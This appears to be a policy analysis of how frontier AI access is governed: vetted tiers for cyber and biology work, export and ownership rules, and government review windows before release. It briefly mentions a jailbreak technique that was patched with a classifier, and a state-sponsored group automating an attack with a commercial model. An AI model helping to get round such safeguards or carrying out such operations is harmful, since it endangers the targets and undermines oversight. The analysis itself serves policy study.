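Anthropic and OpenAI treat rejected applicants differently. Anthropic lets them try again after seven days. OpenAI tells users that Daybreak verification allows no retries or appeals, and that support staff cannot override a result or give further details about why it occurred. OpenAI has also removed some individuals from Daybreak Blue because of a technical error in its own verification process, apologised, and told them to reapply with no guarantee of getting back in. Losing access this way is a serious penalty for a freelancer in the middle of a job.

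Waiting times depend on the tier. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access applications in two days and Red Team Access applications in two weeks, though high demand has slowed Red Team decisions. It sets no target for Specialized Access because it reviews each application in depth with the US government.

Both companies are stricter about biology. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* is open only to organisations, and the research has to fit the institution's mission. The customer must name someone responsible for watching for insider threats and report any suspected misuse to OpenAI within 24 hours. OpenAI can suspend access without a refund, and the customer has to cover OpenAI's costs if a third party sues over use that broke the terms. Approval gives a laboratory access only to the mainline models, and it must apply separately for GPT-Rosalind, the company's most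 capable biology model. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* offers less restricted services to select institutions that already have service agreements with the company, and OpenAI calls the approach conservative.

Anthropic was at an earlier stage. In August, its *Expanding support for scientists* said that researchers in biology and chemistry would be limited to Opus models for now. Anthropic was setting up a programme with the US government to let life-science professionals use Mythos-class models, and had enrolled the first participants.

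One plausible reason for the difference is that defending against a threat takes less time in security than in biology. A company that learns of a flaw can often patch it within days, whereas a vaccine takes far longer to develop and distribute. Giving trusted people a head start therefore provides less protection in biology, and admitting the wrong person could do more harm.

### What a government can add

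All of these schemes could run without government involvement, and the cyber schemes mostly do. But governments have powers that companies lack, and supporters of public involvement want governments to use them at several points.

A government can set the criteria for vetting users. Each company now writes its own rules, so an applicant whom Anthropic rejects can apply to OpenAI and hope for a more lenient reviewer. Common criteria would prevent this, and a published standard could give honest applicants a right of appeal.

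The government can also choose the partners, as the Commerce Department did when it attached a list of approved organisations to its letter of 26 June. Anthropic's joint reviews for Specialized Access are a milder version of this. An early October edition of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* said that the company was working with the government to make more organisations eligible, in the United States and abroad. Officials may know that a respectable-looking firm is a front for a foreign intelligence service, which Anthropic could not discover from paperwork, but they may also favour certain firms unfairly.

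Identity checks and limits on use are stronger when the law supports them. A company can judge whether a passport looks genuine, but the state that issued it can check its own records. A customer who breaks a contract risks losing the account and perhaps being sued. A legislature could also make it a crime to lie on an application or to use a restricted model outside the approved purpose.

The remaining option is to put duties on the companies that rent out computing power. Banks already have to check who their clients are under *know-your-customer* (KYC) rules against money laundering. In 2023, Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that the US government require similar checks from computing providers whose customers develop advanced AI. Later work, which Ansari traces, would also have these providers keep records, verify what customers do and enforce the rules.

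The original proposal was about training, which involves a few large, easily identified customers and long-running jobs. Ansari points out that checks on the use of a finished model would have to handle a very large number of small requests, many generated by other software. Monitoring individual requests also intrudes much more on privacy than recording who rented a cluster of processors for three months, and the law on such monitoring is less developed than the technology.

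KYC rules would reach some people whom a developer's own vetting cannot. People who download an open-weight model don't have to apply to its developer, but they may need to rent machines to run it, and the rental company could vet them. The rules would not reach someone with enough hardware at home. Ansari also rates a wider set of 20 tools for governing models in use and finds that 15 already have a commercial technical basis. That finding assumes that the provider cooperates and that users have low to medium ability. None of the tools is adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself.

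### A proposal for public tiers

Toh and Jain's Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model, published in September 2026, comes closest to a public system. It would sort AI systems into three tiers named for their purpose.

*AI for Learning* (Tier 1) is for students, teachers and anyone who wants to understand the technology. Developers would limit what these systems can do, and in return the public could use them anonymously and download the weights. *AI for Exploration* (Tier 2) is for research, product development and business. Its less capable systems could be broadly available, while stronger ones would require registration, proof of identity and recorded use. *Full-Scale Frontier AI* (Tier 3) is for the most capable systems and for high-stakes work such as defence, aviation and finance. Only vetted organisations could use it, with full logging, and nobody could download the weights. There is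 a ceiling above Tier 3, and no one should build a system beyond it.

Four axes determine where a system belongs:

- Capability: assessors would look at the computing power used in training, results on standard benchmarks, and tests of dangerous abilities. The dangerous-ability tests should count most at the boundary between Tiers 2 and 3.
- Autonomy: the scale runs from 0, for a system that only responds to prompts, to 4, for one that can acquire resources, create other agents or change its own deployment. At level 3 a system already works for long periods with authority to act on the outside world. Levels 3 and 4 push it towards Tier 3.
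- Consequences of the domain: a system for controlling infrastructure or designing biological material belongs in a higher tier than an equally capable general assistant.
- Usage and safety: the declared purpose sets a minimum tier. Assessors also examine the system's safety record and whether its safeguards survive deliberate attempts to train them away.

Each axis yields a tier from 1 to 3, and the system gets the highest of them:

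T = max{T_C, T_A, T_D, T_S}

A model's tier is the highest of its scores for capability (C), autonomy (A), domain (D), and usage and safety (S). A coding agent of middling ability that runs for days with permission to change a company's live systems might score 3 for autonomy and 2 on the others, which puts it in Tier 3. An average of 2.25 would probably have left it in Tier 2. Using the maximum is more cautious, since one serious danger is enough to justify the higher tier, but it also means that a single faulty measurement can restrict a fairly harmless system. A developer also cannot move a model out of Tier 3 by calling it a tutor if its capability alone qualifies it for that tier.

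Toh and Jain then set a limit on how widely people may use a system. They write the breadth of access as X, from 0 (nobody) to 1 (anonymous downloads for all), and require that X ≤ B(C, A, D, S). B never rises as capability, autonomy or the stakes go up, never falls as demonstrated safety improves, and reaches zero at the ceiling. They give no values for B and no numerical cut-offs between tiers, so the formula shows only the direction in which access should change, and whoever runs the system must make the difficult decisions.

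One proposal is for independent bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, to certify each system's tier, rather than developers or legislators. Developers can act quickly, but they would be assessing their own systems. Legislators' thresholds are authoritative, but they are coarse and slow to set. An international standards body would publish the criteria for certification, much as the Internet Engineering Task Force publishes standards for internet protocols.

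Fable 5 would be hard to place in a tier. If assessors directly tested the model it shares with Mythos 5, both products would land in Tier 3 and the public would lose access to Fable. If they tested Fable with its classifiers running, it might pass for Tier 2. Toh and Jain do not settle which test is right, and for a product with as many users as Fable, that choice matters more than the formula.

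### Useful, correctable and available to defenders

The argument for keeping a model behind a controlled service is usually called *structured access*, the name Toby Shevlane gave it in 2022. As Toh and Jain summarize it, the developer offers a model's abilities through an interface it controls, so that it can enforce rules on use, monitor what happens and revoke access. Nobody can foresee every misuse before a release, but a provider that runs the only copies can learn from real use and correct its mistakes while everyone else continues to benefit.

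For example, Anthropic repaired Fable 5 in June by training a classifier against the technique that Amazon reported. It could apply the classifier to every user because no user had a copy of the old version. If Anthropic had released nothing, fewer outsiders would have been looking for the weakness.

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, argued in 2025 for *differential access*, which means giving defenders dangerous abilities before others get them. Attackers will probably obtain comparable tools before long, from a rival developer or as open weights, so what matters is how much defenders repair by then. Delaying release for everyone wastes that time because defenders have to wait too. OpenAI gave the same reason for expanding Daybreak in August, saying it wanted trusted defenders to have its best models before attackers used AI at scale.

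There is some evidence that the tools help. The chief technology officer of SpecterOps, a security company with early access to GPT-5.6-Cyber, said the model took less than a day to do work that earlier models had failed to finish in weeks of on-and-off attempts. OpenAI chose to publish that testimonial, so it doesn't show what a typical customer gets. The argument also depends on defenders developing and installing fixes for the flaws they discover.

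Tiers may also make strict public safeguards easier to maintain. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were facing high refusal rates across the leading models. If a provider offers only one version, complaints about refusals put pressure on it to loosen the safeguards for everyone. With a separate tier for professionals, it can keep the public version strict and let security engineers apply for broader access.

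Supporters disagree about how many people to let in. Suppose, for illustration, that one in 500 people admitted should have been rejected. A programme of 40 members would then have an average of 0.08 bad members, so most likely none, while a programme of 10,000 would have an average of 20. But the larger programme would also give the tools to 250 times as many defenders. Which size is better depends on how much harm one bad member can do before the provider notices, and on how much of the world's important software the first 40 members look after.

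### Applicants without a large institution behind them

Vetting tends to favour large, well-known organisations. In *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, O'Shei (2026) raises this objection about open-source software, which volunteers often maintain and nearly every company uses. O'Shei argues that big firms can afford the contracts and compliance work that vetted access requires, but the open-source projects they depend on cannot. Their maintainers are left to deal with the bugs that other people's automated tools find. O'Shei still welcomes the head start for defenders, but wants the software hardened before similar models become widely accessible.

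The objection is weaker for the lower tiers than it was in April. Anthropic says open-source maintainers, independent researchers and bug bounty hunters can apply for Defense Access from an ordinary paid plan, though on the cheapest plan they also have to buy usage credits for Mythos. OpenAI offers selected maintainers of critical projects credits and conditional access to Codex Security, its tool for finding and fixing flaws. It has also told customers that a contract or purchase alone would not secure access to GPT-5.5-Cyber, which is in a higher tier.

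At the higher access tiers, the obstacle is a lack of institutional standing. Anthropic's Red Team Access is closed to individuals. A company's in-house team can support its application with the cybersecurity section of an annual report, a recognised security certificate or a paid bug bounty programme that has run for at least a year. This evidence is reasonable to require because it is hard to fake, but a lone expert with a long record of finding serious flaws will not have it. Anthropic accepts alternative proofs from small testing firms, which partly solves the problem, and it could extend this approach to individuals by accepting a public record of past discoveries. OpenAI already considers individuals for Daybreak Red.

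Access for biology work is harder for outsiders to get. OpenAI's trusted-access form requires an institution whose mission fits the research, which rules out independent scientists. Toh and Jain accept that restricting the strongest systems concentrates power in fewer hands. They propose keeping Tier 2 broad and guaranteeing access to the upper tiers for auditors and for researchers who test safeguards.

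Another remedy is to let people benefit from a model without giving them access to it. Under Anthropic's managed-service rules, an approved firm can use the model to examine the software of a hospital that would never pass the vetting or think to apply. Anthropic has also begun to accept applications for defensive products whose users cannot direct the model or see its raw output. OpenAI's guidance for its earlier trusted-access scheme ruled out any such use for customers or outside users.

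Some maintainers will remain outside all of these arrangements. Volunteers who look after small code libraries would have to hear of the programme, pay for a subscription and show a passport to an AI company, and some will refuse. Their projects will then benefit only if somebody with access scans the code and sends a usable fix with the bug report.

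## The case for limits by country and nationality

Access tiers require somebody to judge applicants one at a time. A government worried about a rival state can use a cruder test and turn away everyone connected with that country, whatever they want the model for. But a person or company can be connected with a country in several ways, and a rule based on one kind of connection misses applicants whom a rule based on another would catch.

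### Location, citizenship, ownership and storage

Suppose the United States wants to deny China access to an American model. It could bar users who are in China, users who are Chinese citizens, or customers with Chinese owners. It could also forbid the developer from storing the model's weights in China. The table shows how rules on location, citizenship and ownership would apply to three users.

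| User | Location rule | Citizenship rule | Ownership rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Chinese citizen at an American bank in New York | Allowed | Barred | Allowed |
| An American employee of the same bank, visiting Shanghai | Barred | Allowed | Allowed |
| A Singaporean engineer at a Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary | Allowed | Allowed | Barred |

A storage rule would let all three use the model, because none of them receives the file.

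To enforce a location rule, a provider looks up the country of the user's internet address and may compare it with the country of their phone number and payment card. These checks are automatic and cost little. However, the provider sees only where a connection enters the public internet, so it may not notice when a virtual private network (VPN) relays the traffic through another country.

Citizenship is much harder to check, because the provider needs documents from every user. A passport proves that its holder has one citizenship but doesn't rule out another. US export law also excludes permanent residents and some refugees from its definition of "foreign persons", so Anthropic would have needed to know its users' immigration status too in order to apply the order of 12 June accurately. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) reports that the Commerce Department gave the company 90 minutes to comply.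 Anthropic later changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect data on citizenship and nationality. That could make a similar order easier to obey, but the company would then hold sensitive information about many people who pose no threat.

To enforce an ownership rule, a provider can ask business customers who owns them and check the answers against company registers. But some registers don't name the real owners, and one person can hold shares on behalf of another. Ownership through a chain of companies can also be measured in more than one way. If a Chinese group owns 60% of a holding company, which owns 60% of a firm in Singapore, the group has a majority at each step, but its share of the firm is only 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%. A rule with a 50% threshold has to specify whether it applies to the stake at each step or to the multiplied share. An ownership rule also misses an employee of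 a restricted firm who signs up for a personal account.

Storage is the easiest of these for a developer to control, because the developer chooses which data centres receive the weights. It can encrypt the weights, limit who may copy them and write the permitted countries into its cloud contracts, but it cannot trace a stolen copy.

A storage rule also does not restrict remote use. The American law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control office, has historically not treated remote use of software on an American server as an export. This held as long as the foreign user could not download the software and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

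### A control on weights that never took effect

BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, to control where model weights go. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) describes a new control on the weights of certain advanced closed models and worldwide licence requirements for advanced chips. The rule set the threshold for models at 10²⁶ training operations, ten times the European Union's threshold for systemic risk. It did not cover open weights and made broad exceptions for companies based in the United States and 18 allied countries.

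Under the rule, an American developer that wanted a local company in the Gulf to host its strongest model would have had to apply for a licence. People in the Gulf could still have used the model through servers in the United States. The rule was therefore meant to prevent the loss of the model file, and had little to do with how foreign customers used the model.

Industry and allied governments protested. On 13 May 2025, two days before the main requirements were due to apply, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). The control on weights stayed in the regulations, unenforced, until BIS removed it in November 2026, so it provides no evidence about whether storage rules work. The June 2026 order instead restricted remote use. HSF Kramer calls it the first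 use of export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier AI models.

### Renting chips in a third country

Denying a rival the best American models achieves less if the rival can train its own on American chips. Since November 2023 the United States has required licences for advanced chips going to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. In May 2026 guidance, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) confirmed that this requirement covers their subsidiaries elsewhere (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026). A Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary needed a licence to receive the chips, but it could rent the same chips from a Malaysian data centre. BIS had taken the view in 2009 and 2014 that its export rules did not cover providing computing power over the internet.

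A new rule narrowed that gap on 19 November 2026. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an exporter needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go into a data centre that supplies significant computing power to such companies. The data centre can be anywhere in the world, because the rule depends on where the customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters.

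Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for "significant" as 12,000,000 units of total processing performance. That measure is roughly a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H200 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a score of about 15,832. The limit is therefore equivalent to

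12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H200 chips.

If those chips ran at 40% of their top speed, they would need a little over a year to complete 10²⁵ training operations at the commonly used 16-bit precision. That would be far too slow for a laboratory trying to keep up with the leaders. But if a large model takes eight chips to run, as the largest Llama 3.1 did, the same 758 chips could run more than 90 copies. The threshold therefore limits training much more than the use of a finished model.

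Data centres have to investigate who owns and controls their customers. They cannot avoid the rule by splitting work across sites that operate as one system, because BIS adds the sites together. The rule also covers changes of use, so an owner who bought chips for European customers may need a licence before renting them to a Chinese group. Data centres that already supplied such companies above the limit got 90 days to obtain a licence. BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses what an online shop or social network shows its users.

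The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will divert them. Companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt if the required reports are filed. Combining a location rule with an ownership exception is sensible if the aim is to keep American cloud companies in those markets, but it means that a Malaysian company needs a licence to equip a data centre in its own country while an American competitor there does not.

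American policy has not always been to deny access, however. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for H200-class chips going to China and Macau. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* lists conditions for these sales. For example, the exporter must describe the buyer's know-your-customer checks, and it may export no more than half as much total computing power as it ships to American customers for domestic use. A Chinese company could therefore apply to buy a powerful American chip in the same year that Anthropic had to bar a Canadian from Fable 5.

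### Anthropic's ban on Chinese-owned customers

Companies have adopted ownership tests without a government requiring them to. Anthropic had long refused to serve customers in China, but Chinese groups could still sign up through subsidiaries abroad. In September 2025 it changed its terms to exclude any organisation more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from countries it does not serve, wherever the organisation operates. Anthropic argued that governments such as China's can legally force companies to share data or help intelligence services. It also worried that such customers would distil its models to help build competing ones.

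This test fits the fear of Chinese military intelligence, which Lutnick's June letter reportedly cited, better than a ban on all foreigners does. It would have let the French engineer in Chicago and nearly all of Anthropic's other foreign customers keep using Fable 5. Anthropic could have applied it to business accounts without collecting anyone's passport, but it is weaker for individual accounts. A front company or an officer with a borrowed identity could also pass, though the citizenship rule would have been weak against both too.

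The ban was voluntary, so a customer excluded by one company could try another. A government could require every developer to apply the same test and punish false statements about ownership. It could also help identify hidden owners, whom an intelligence agency is better placed to find than a company is.

### Countries that shut a foreign model out

A country can also use a location rule to keep out a foreign company's model. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian ChatGPT users' data, citing doubts about the legal basis for training on personal information and the lack of an age check. OpenAI blocked access from Italy, then restored it four weeks later after adding privacy notices, a way to object to the use of personal data for training, and a step for users to confirm their age.

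The Garante issued a similar order against the Chinese company DeepSeek in January 2025. DeepSeek had told the regulator that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. Its app nonetheless disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores. In South Korea, DeepSeek suspended new downloads in February 2025 after the privacy regulator raised concerns, but people who already had the app could keep using it. Downloads resumed in April. Australia and Taiwan imposed narrower bans, which covered government systems.

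These blocks were meant mainly to protect a country's residents from a provider that might misuse their data, not to keep a dangerous ability from them. A company in Milan could therefore address much of the concern by downloading DeepSeek's open weights and running the model on its own servers, without sending anything to China.

The main lesson for American policy is that enforcing a restriction depends on whose cooperation it requires. OpenAI wanted to return to the Italian market and changed its product within a month. DeepSeek disputed the regulator's authority, so the block depended on other companies with business in Italy. An export order has an advantage because the developer and its servers are usually within the government's reach.

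### What denying a rival could achieve

Denying a rival state the best models extends the head start that access tiers give defenders. If the rival's hackers get a model like Mythos 5 six months late, defenders will have fixed many of the flaws the hackers could have found in the software of armies, banks and power companies. A country rule also doesn't require officials to prove what a particular user intends, which would be nearly impossible with a foreign intelligence officer.

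State hackers use commercial American models. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes a case from late 2025, disclosed by Anthropic, in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used a commercially available model, with software built around it, to automate most of an operation against about thirty targets. The case shows that a rival wants these tools and that the location and ownership rules Anthropic already had did not stop the group from using them.

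Export control is also fast. BIS already has licensing officers, lists of restricted parties and penalties that companies take seriously. In June it stopped all outside use of two models within hours of sending a letter, whereas a vetting programme for millions of users would have taken months to build. There is little public evidence that foreign intelligence officers were using Mythos 5 that week, but if officials believed they were, acting quickly mattered a great deal, even if the category of restricted users was badly drawn.

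Chatham House, a British think tank, objects that restrictions on valuable technology, whether models or chips, will not fully prevent its spread. It adds that restricting a finished model just before release does not slow development of the next one, and that shutting out foreign safety institutes weakens the shared evidence about risks. The last point applies to the June order, which treated the British staff of the UK's AI Security Institute like any other outsiders, although the institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards.

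Supporters of controls can accept that the technology will spread and still argue that slowing a rival is enough. BIS says only that the restrictions in its November rule will "undermine" the ability of companies in countries of concern to train advanced models on American chips. A laboratory limited to fewer or older chips will release its models later, and its government will also get the resulting tools later.

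This reply is much stronger for computing power than for access to hosted models. Training needs thousands of chips for weeks or months, and the chips are expensive to replace and hard to hide, while a hacking team may need only one working account. If open-weight models are four to seven months behind closed ones, as the AI Security Institute estimated in July, a ban on using a hosted model delays a team that can run open weights by a few months at most. That could still be enough time to patch the most important systems, if the people responsible for them have the model.

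### Allies and the G7 talks

Many of those people work in allied countries, and the June order cut them off too. According to Chatham House, Anthropic had offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiations, and the EU lost that access days later. Banks and governments in Europe and the United States run much of the same software, so a flaw that a European bank leaves unpatched can hurt its American partners.

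G7 leaders met in Évian, France, three days after the order. *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access for cutting-edge US AI models* (Rose, Rinke and Payne, 2026) reports that delegates at the opening dinner raised a possible exemption with US representatives, mainly Lutnick. It would have let a limited number of trusted partners use the American models despite the ban. One diplomatic source said these partners could have been countries or companies.

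If the exemption applied to a whole country, the provider could admit that country's citizens or residents, but it would face all the problems of checking who they are. If it applied to a company, the provider could admit the company much as Anthropic admits the members of Project Glasswing, and the nationality of the company's staff might not matter. The Commerce Department exempted companies rather than countries in its list of 26 June, but all of them were American.

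At a lunch on the last day of the G7 summit, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, argued that European access to the best models was also in America's interest, because the two sides use each other's technology and have interconnected financial systems (techpartner.news, *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*, 2026). At the same lunch, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a US-led alliance to set rules for AI. Canada supported the idea, but *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (Constantin, 2026) reports no binding outcome.

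The leaders adopted nine statements, on subjects from cancer to critical minerals, but none dealt with access to models. In *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron* (Macron, 2026), the French president says that democracies must keep frontier models away from authoritarian regimes, but that "the answer cannot be a lack of cooperation between democracies". He announced a platform for a number of democracies to set common standards and share information about security, and said ministers would meet in September to finalise the work. The agreement was to continue talks, and it did not promise any country a model.

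The need became less urgent when Lutnick lifted the order on 30 June. But Anthropic kept consulting officials about access for foreign organisations, so a European bank that wants the model still depends on decisions by US officials and Anthropic. There are no published criteria for those decisions, which a trusted-partner agreement might have provided.

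## The case for delaying or withholding release

A rule on when a developer may release a model needs only a date, because everyone outside the developer waits for the same day, whereas any rule on who may use the model requires somebody to identify the users. Supporters of timing rules also argue that a government can stop a release much more easily than it can reverse one.

### The staged release of GPT-2

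The practice of delaying a model's release began in February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) that could continue a prompt with several paragraphs of plausible text. OpenAI worried that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations, so it first published a version about a twelfth of the size, then larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November.

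Between releases, OpenAI and its research partners looked for reasons to stop. In a Cornell University survey, readers gave the full model's text an average credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, barely more than the 6.72 they gave the next-largest version. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute found that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. OpenAI also built a detector that identified about 95% of the full model's text. By November, OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse, so it released the full model.

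OpenAI could delay only its own release. In August two Brown University graduates trained a copy of the full GPT-2 model with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing, and published it ten weeks before OpenAI released the original. Many researchers thought OpenAI had exaggerated GPT-2's danger, and they were probably right, but OpenAI couldn't be sure of that in February. Releasing smaller versions first gave it some evidence before each irreversible step. Supporters of government delays want the same chance to learn about models that can break into computers, but they want someone other than the developer to decide when to release them.

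### What happens if the reviewer stays silent

A government can control timing in four main ways, which the table lists from weakest to strongest.

| Instrument | What starts the clock | What stops it | If officials stay silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | The developer reaches a threshold or prepares a release | The developer files the notice | The release goes ahead |
| Review window | Officials get access to the model | The fixed period ends | The release goes ahead |
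| Approval before release | The developer applies | The authority decides | The model stays unreleased |
| Emergency halt or recall | Officials serve an order | The order expires, or officials or a court lift it | The model returns if the order has an expiry date, and otherwise stays off |

The last column can matter more than the length of the wait, as it did in American drug law. Under a 1938 law, a company could sell a new drug 60 days after applying unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected. In 1960 and 1961 Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, kept thalidomide off the American market by repeatedly finding the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days. The drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of children elsewhere. In 1962 Congress changed the default, so a company now has to wait for approval however long the review takes.

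Notice requirements burden developers least. Under the European Union's AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model reaching the systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations of training compute, or of learning that it will. The developer can keep training without waiting for a reply. In the United States, the proposed FRONTIER Act would make developers publish a report on a new model's abilities, restrictions and risks. They could publish it on the day of release, which would inform the public but give officials no time to act beforehand.

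### The voluntary window in Executive Order 14409

Anthropic and OpenAI had given the Commerce Department's testers access to models before release since 2024, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida. The White House's order of 2 June 2026 added a maximum period, a threshold and a role for the government in choosing partners.

The developer may give officials access to the model for "up to 30 days" before its planned release to "other trusted partners". The developer picks the release date, and 30 days is the maximum, so a developer that hands the model over a week before that date still complies. Officials don't have to reach a verdict, and the developer can release the model as planned without waiting for one or fixing what they find.

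The order sets no period between the partner release and the public release. GPT-5.6's 13-day preview fell between the two, because partners already had the model. The 30-day limit therefore did not cap how long the public could have had to wait.

The director of the US National Security Agency decides which models count as covered frontier models. The agencies measure only cyber abilities, so a model that was good at designing pathogens but poor at hacking would not be covered. Because the threshold is classified, a developer may have to tell the government about an unfinished model to find out whether it is covered.

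The order also contains a disclaimer that nothing "in this section" authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. The disclaimer applies only to that section, and a later section preserves the powers agencies already had by law. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used one of those powers, export control, to require a licence for Fable 5.

Two think tank critiques, one from the right (the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done*, 2026) and one from the left (the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, 2026), concluded that the scheme amounted to licensing. Informal pressure is in one respect worse for a developer than a licensing law, because a law would let the developer file an application, receive a decision and probably appeal it.

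An earlier draft would have allowed the government up to 90 days. According to BGR Group (2026), a Washington lobbying firm, President Trump was due to sign that draft on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks raised concerns. Some industry officials had wanted 14 days. Accounts differ on whether the 90 days would have been compulsory; BGR Group describes the window as voluntary in both versions. Sean Cooksey, a managing director at BGR Group and a former counsel to Vice President Vance, thought the signed order was otherwise practically the same.

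Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft of the detailed August framework, according to Axios. The framework was supposed to cover confidentiality, protection of the developer's intellectual property, and security against dishonest staff during the government's access. Officials also discussed open models with companies, in meetings that included Nvidia staff, but Axios's sources gave no details.

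The order's sequence, from government to partners to the public, suits a hosted model, which the developer can still withdraw after public release. Open weights can't be recalled once they are public, so how the framework treats them matters a great deal. Officials might therefore have asked for longer tests of open models, or they might have exempted them to help American developers compete with Chinese ones. Outsiders couldn't tell, because the text was unpublished. On 4 August, five Democratic senators had asked about the government's standards in a letter announced in the Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026).

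### Compulsory windows

Warner, a Virginia Democrat, has proposed making early access mandatory. The American law firm King & Spalding describes his Secure AI Act, introduced in July, in *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026). A developer would have to give the NSA access to a covered model at least 21 days before putting it on the market, and supply the weights and the software needed to run them. The bill covers serious risks to national security, the economy and public health, and it counts abilities that somebody could add by modifying the model. Another Warner bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, provides for 45 days' access.

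Under the Secure AI Act, the NSA would give advice that the developer could ignore. The bill has no rule for tests that are unfinished on day 21, so the developer could release the model anyway. It would be fined only for refusing access, and the fine would be at least $100,000 for each day the model stayed available without the NSA's guidance. A company with revenue of $5 billion over three years takes in about $4.6 million a day, so the minimum fine would be about 2% of its revenue. Some companies might pay that to launch before a competitor, unless a court set the fine much higher.

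The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) discusses a plan that would require CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, to evaluate frontier models but let developers release them once a deadline passed. The requirement "binds in proportion to CAISI's capacity", since an understaffed agency would often miss its deadline. The number of models might be manageable. If each of the roughly five frontier developers released six models a year and each review took 21 days, CAISI would have 30 × 21 ÷ 365 ≈ 1.7 reviews under way on average. It would still need enough skilled testers for months when several companies release models at once.

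A deadline that favours the developer also gives it a reason to cooperate slowly. If officials spend two of the three weeks getting the model to run, they have one week to test it. Kelsey dealt with the same problem by restarting the review period when an application was incomplete. The period could instead start only when reviewers confirm they have everything they need, but a hostile reviewer could then delay it indefinitely.

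### Approval before release

The idea of licensing powerful models predates the 2026 dispute. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), notes that OpenAI openly advocated licensing in 2023. A bill in the 2023–24 U.S. Congress proposed an AI Safety Review Office to oversee frontier models.

Current proposals differ in how much they would require of developers. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a 2025 bill by Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat. It would make developers above a computing threshold submit their models to the Department of Energy for testing. According to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a developer that had not joined the programme could not deploy its model or release it as open source, and would face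 a penalty of $1 million a day if it did. The bill would require developers to take part in testing, but not to pass. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would go further and require approval before release.

Senate leaders were working on a different arrangement in September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report on a draft that would let the government block the release of certain models judged unsafe and let the company challenge the decision in federal court. The negotiators had not published a text or settled how much power the government would have. If a developer could release its model unless officials objected, the draft would work like a review window whenever officials didn't act, even though it would also let them ban a release.

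China already comes close to an approval system. Since August 2023, companies have had to complete a security assessment and file with the authorities before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. The provider applies to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, which forwards the file to the national office. In practice, providers wait until they appear on the official list before launching. The rules set no deadline for the decision, so a service stays off the market for as long as the regulator does not respond.

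Chinese national standards specify what companies must test. The provider prepares at least 2,000 test questions about content, and its model has to refuse at least 95% of those it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. Political content is a main concern, along with discrimination, commercial violations and privacy. The rules do not apply to a company's internal use or to services offered only abroad, and they were not designed to detect whether a model can write cyberattacks.

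Chinese authorities had approved 302 AI services by the end of 2024, and Chinese developers have since come close to the American leaders. Requiring approval before launch evidently does not have to stop an industry. But the Chinese review checks a model's answers to a list of forbidden questions, which is much easier than checking whether an expert attacker could misuse the model, so a serious safety review would probably take longer.

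### Emergency halts and recalls

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, sponsors a bill to prepare for cases in which a government allows a release and then discovers a danger. He argues that procedures should be worked out before an emergency. In his view, the June export-control order proved this, because officials had to improvise with a trade law that offered no graduated options.

Two House bills from July would create such a procedure. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), sponsored by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, addresses dangers before they cause harm. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Lieu introduced with Republican Nathaniel Moran, addresses incidents that have already happened. The European Commission has had its own powers over general-purpose models since 2 August 2026.

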